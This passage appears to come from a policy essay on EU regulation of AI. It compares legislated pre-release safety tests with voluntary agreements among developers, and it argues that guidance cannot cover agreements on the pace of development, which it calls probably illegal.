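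EU legislators could more easily write the safety rule themselves. If a law required every developer to pass a test before releasing a model, developers would not need to promise each other anything, and those outside the agreement would have to comply too. Guidance seems sufficient for sharing warnings and running joint tests, where the main problem is legal uncertainty. Guidance is a poor substitute for legislation on the speed of AI development, because the agreement developers want on that is probably illegal.
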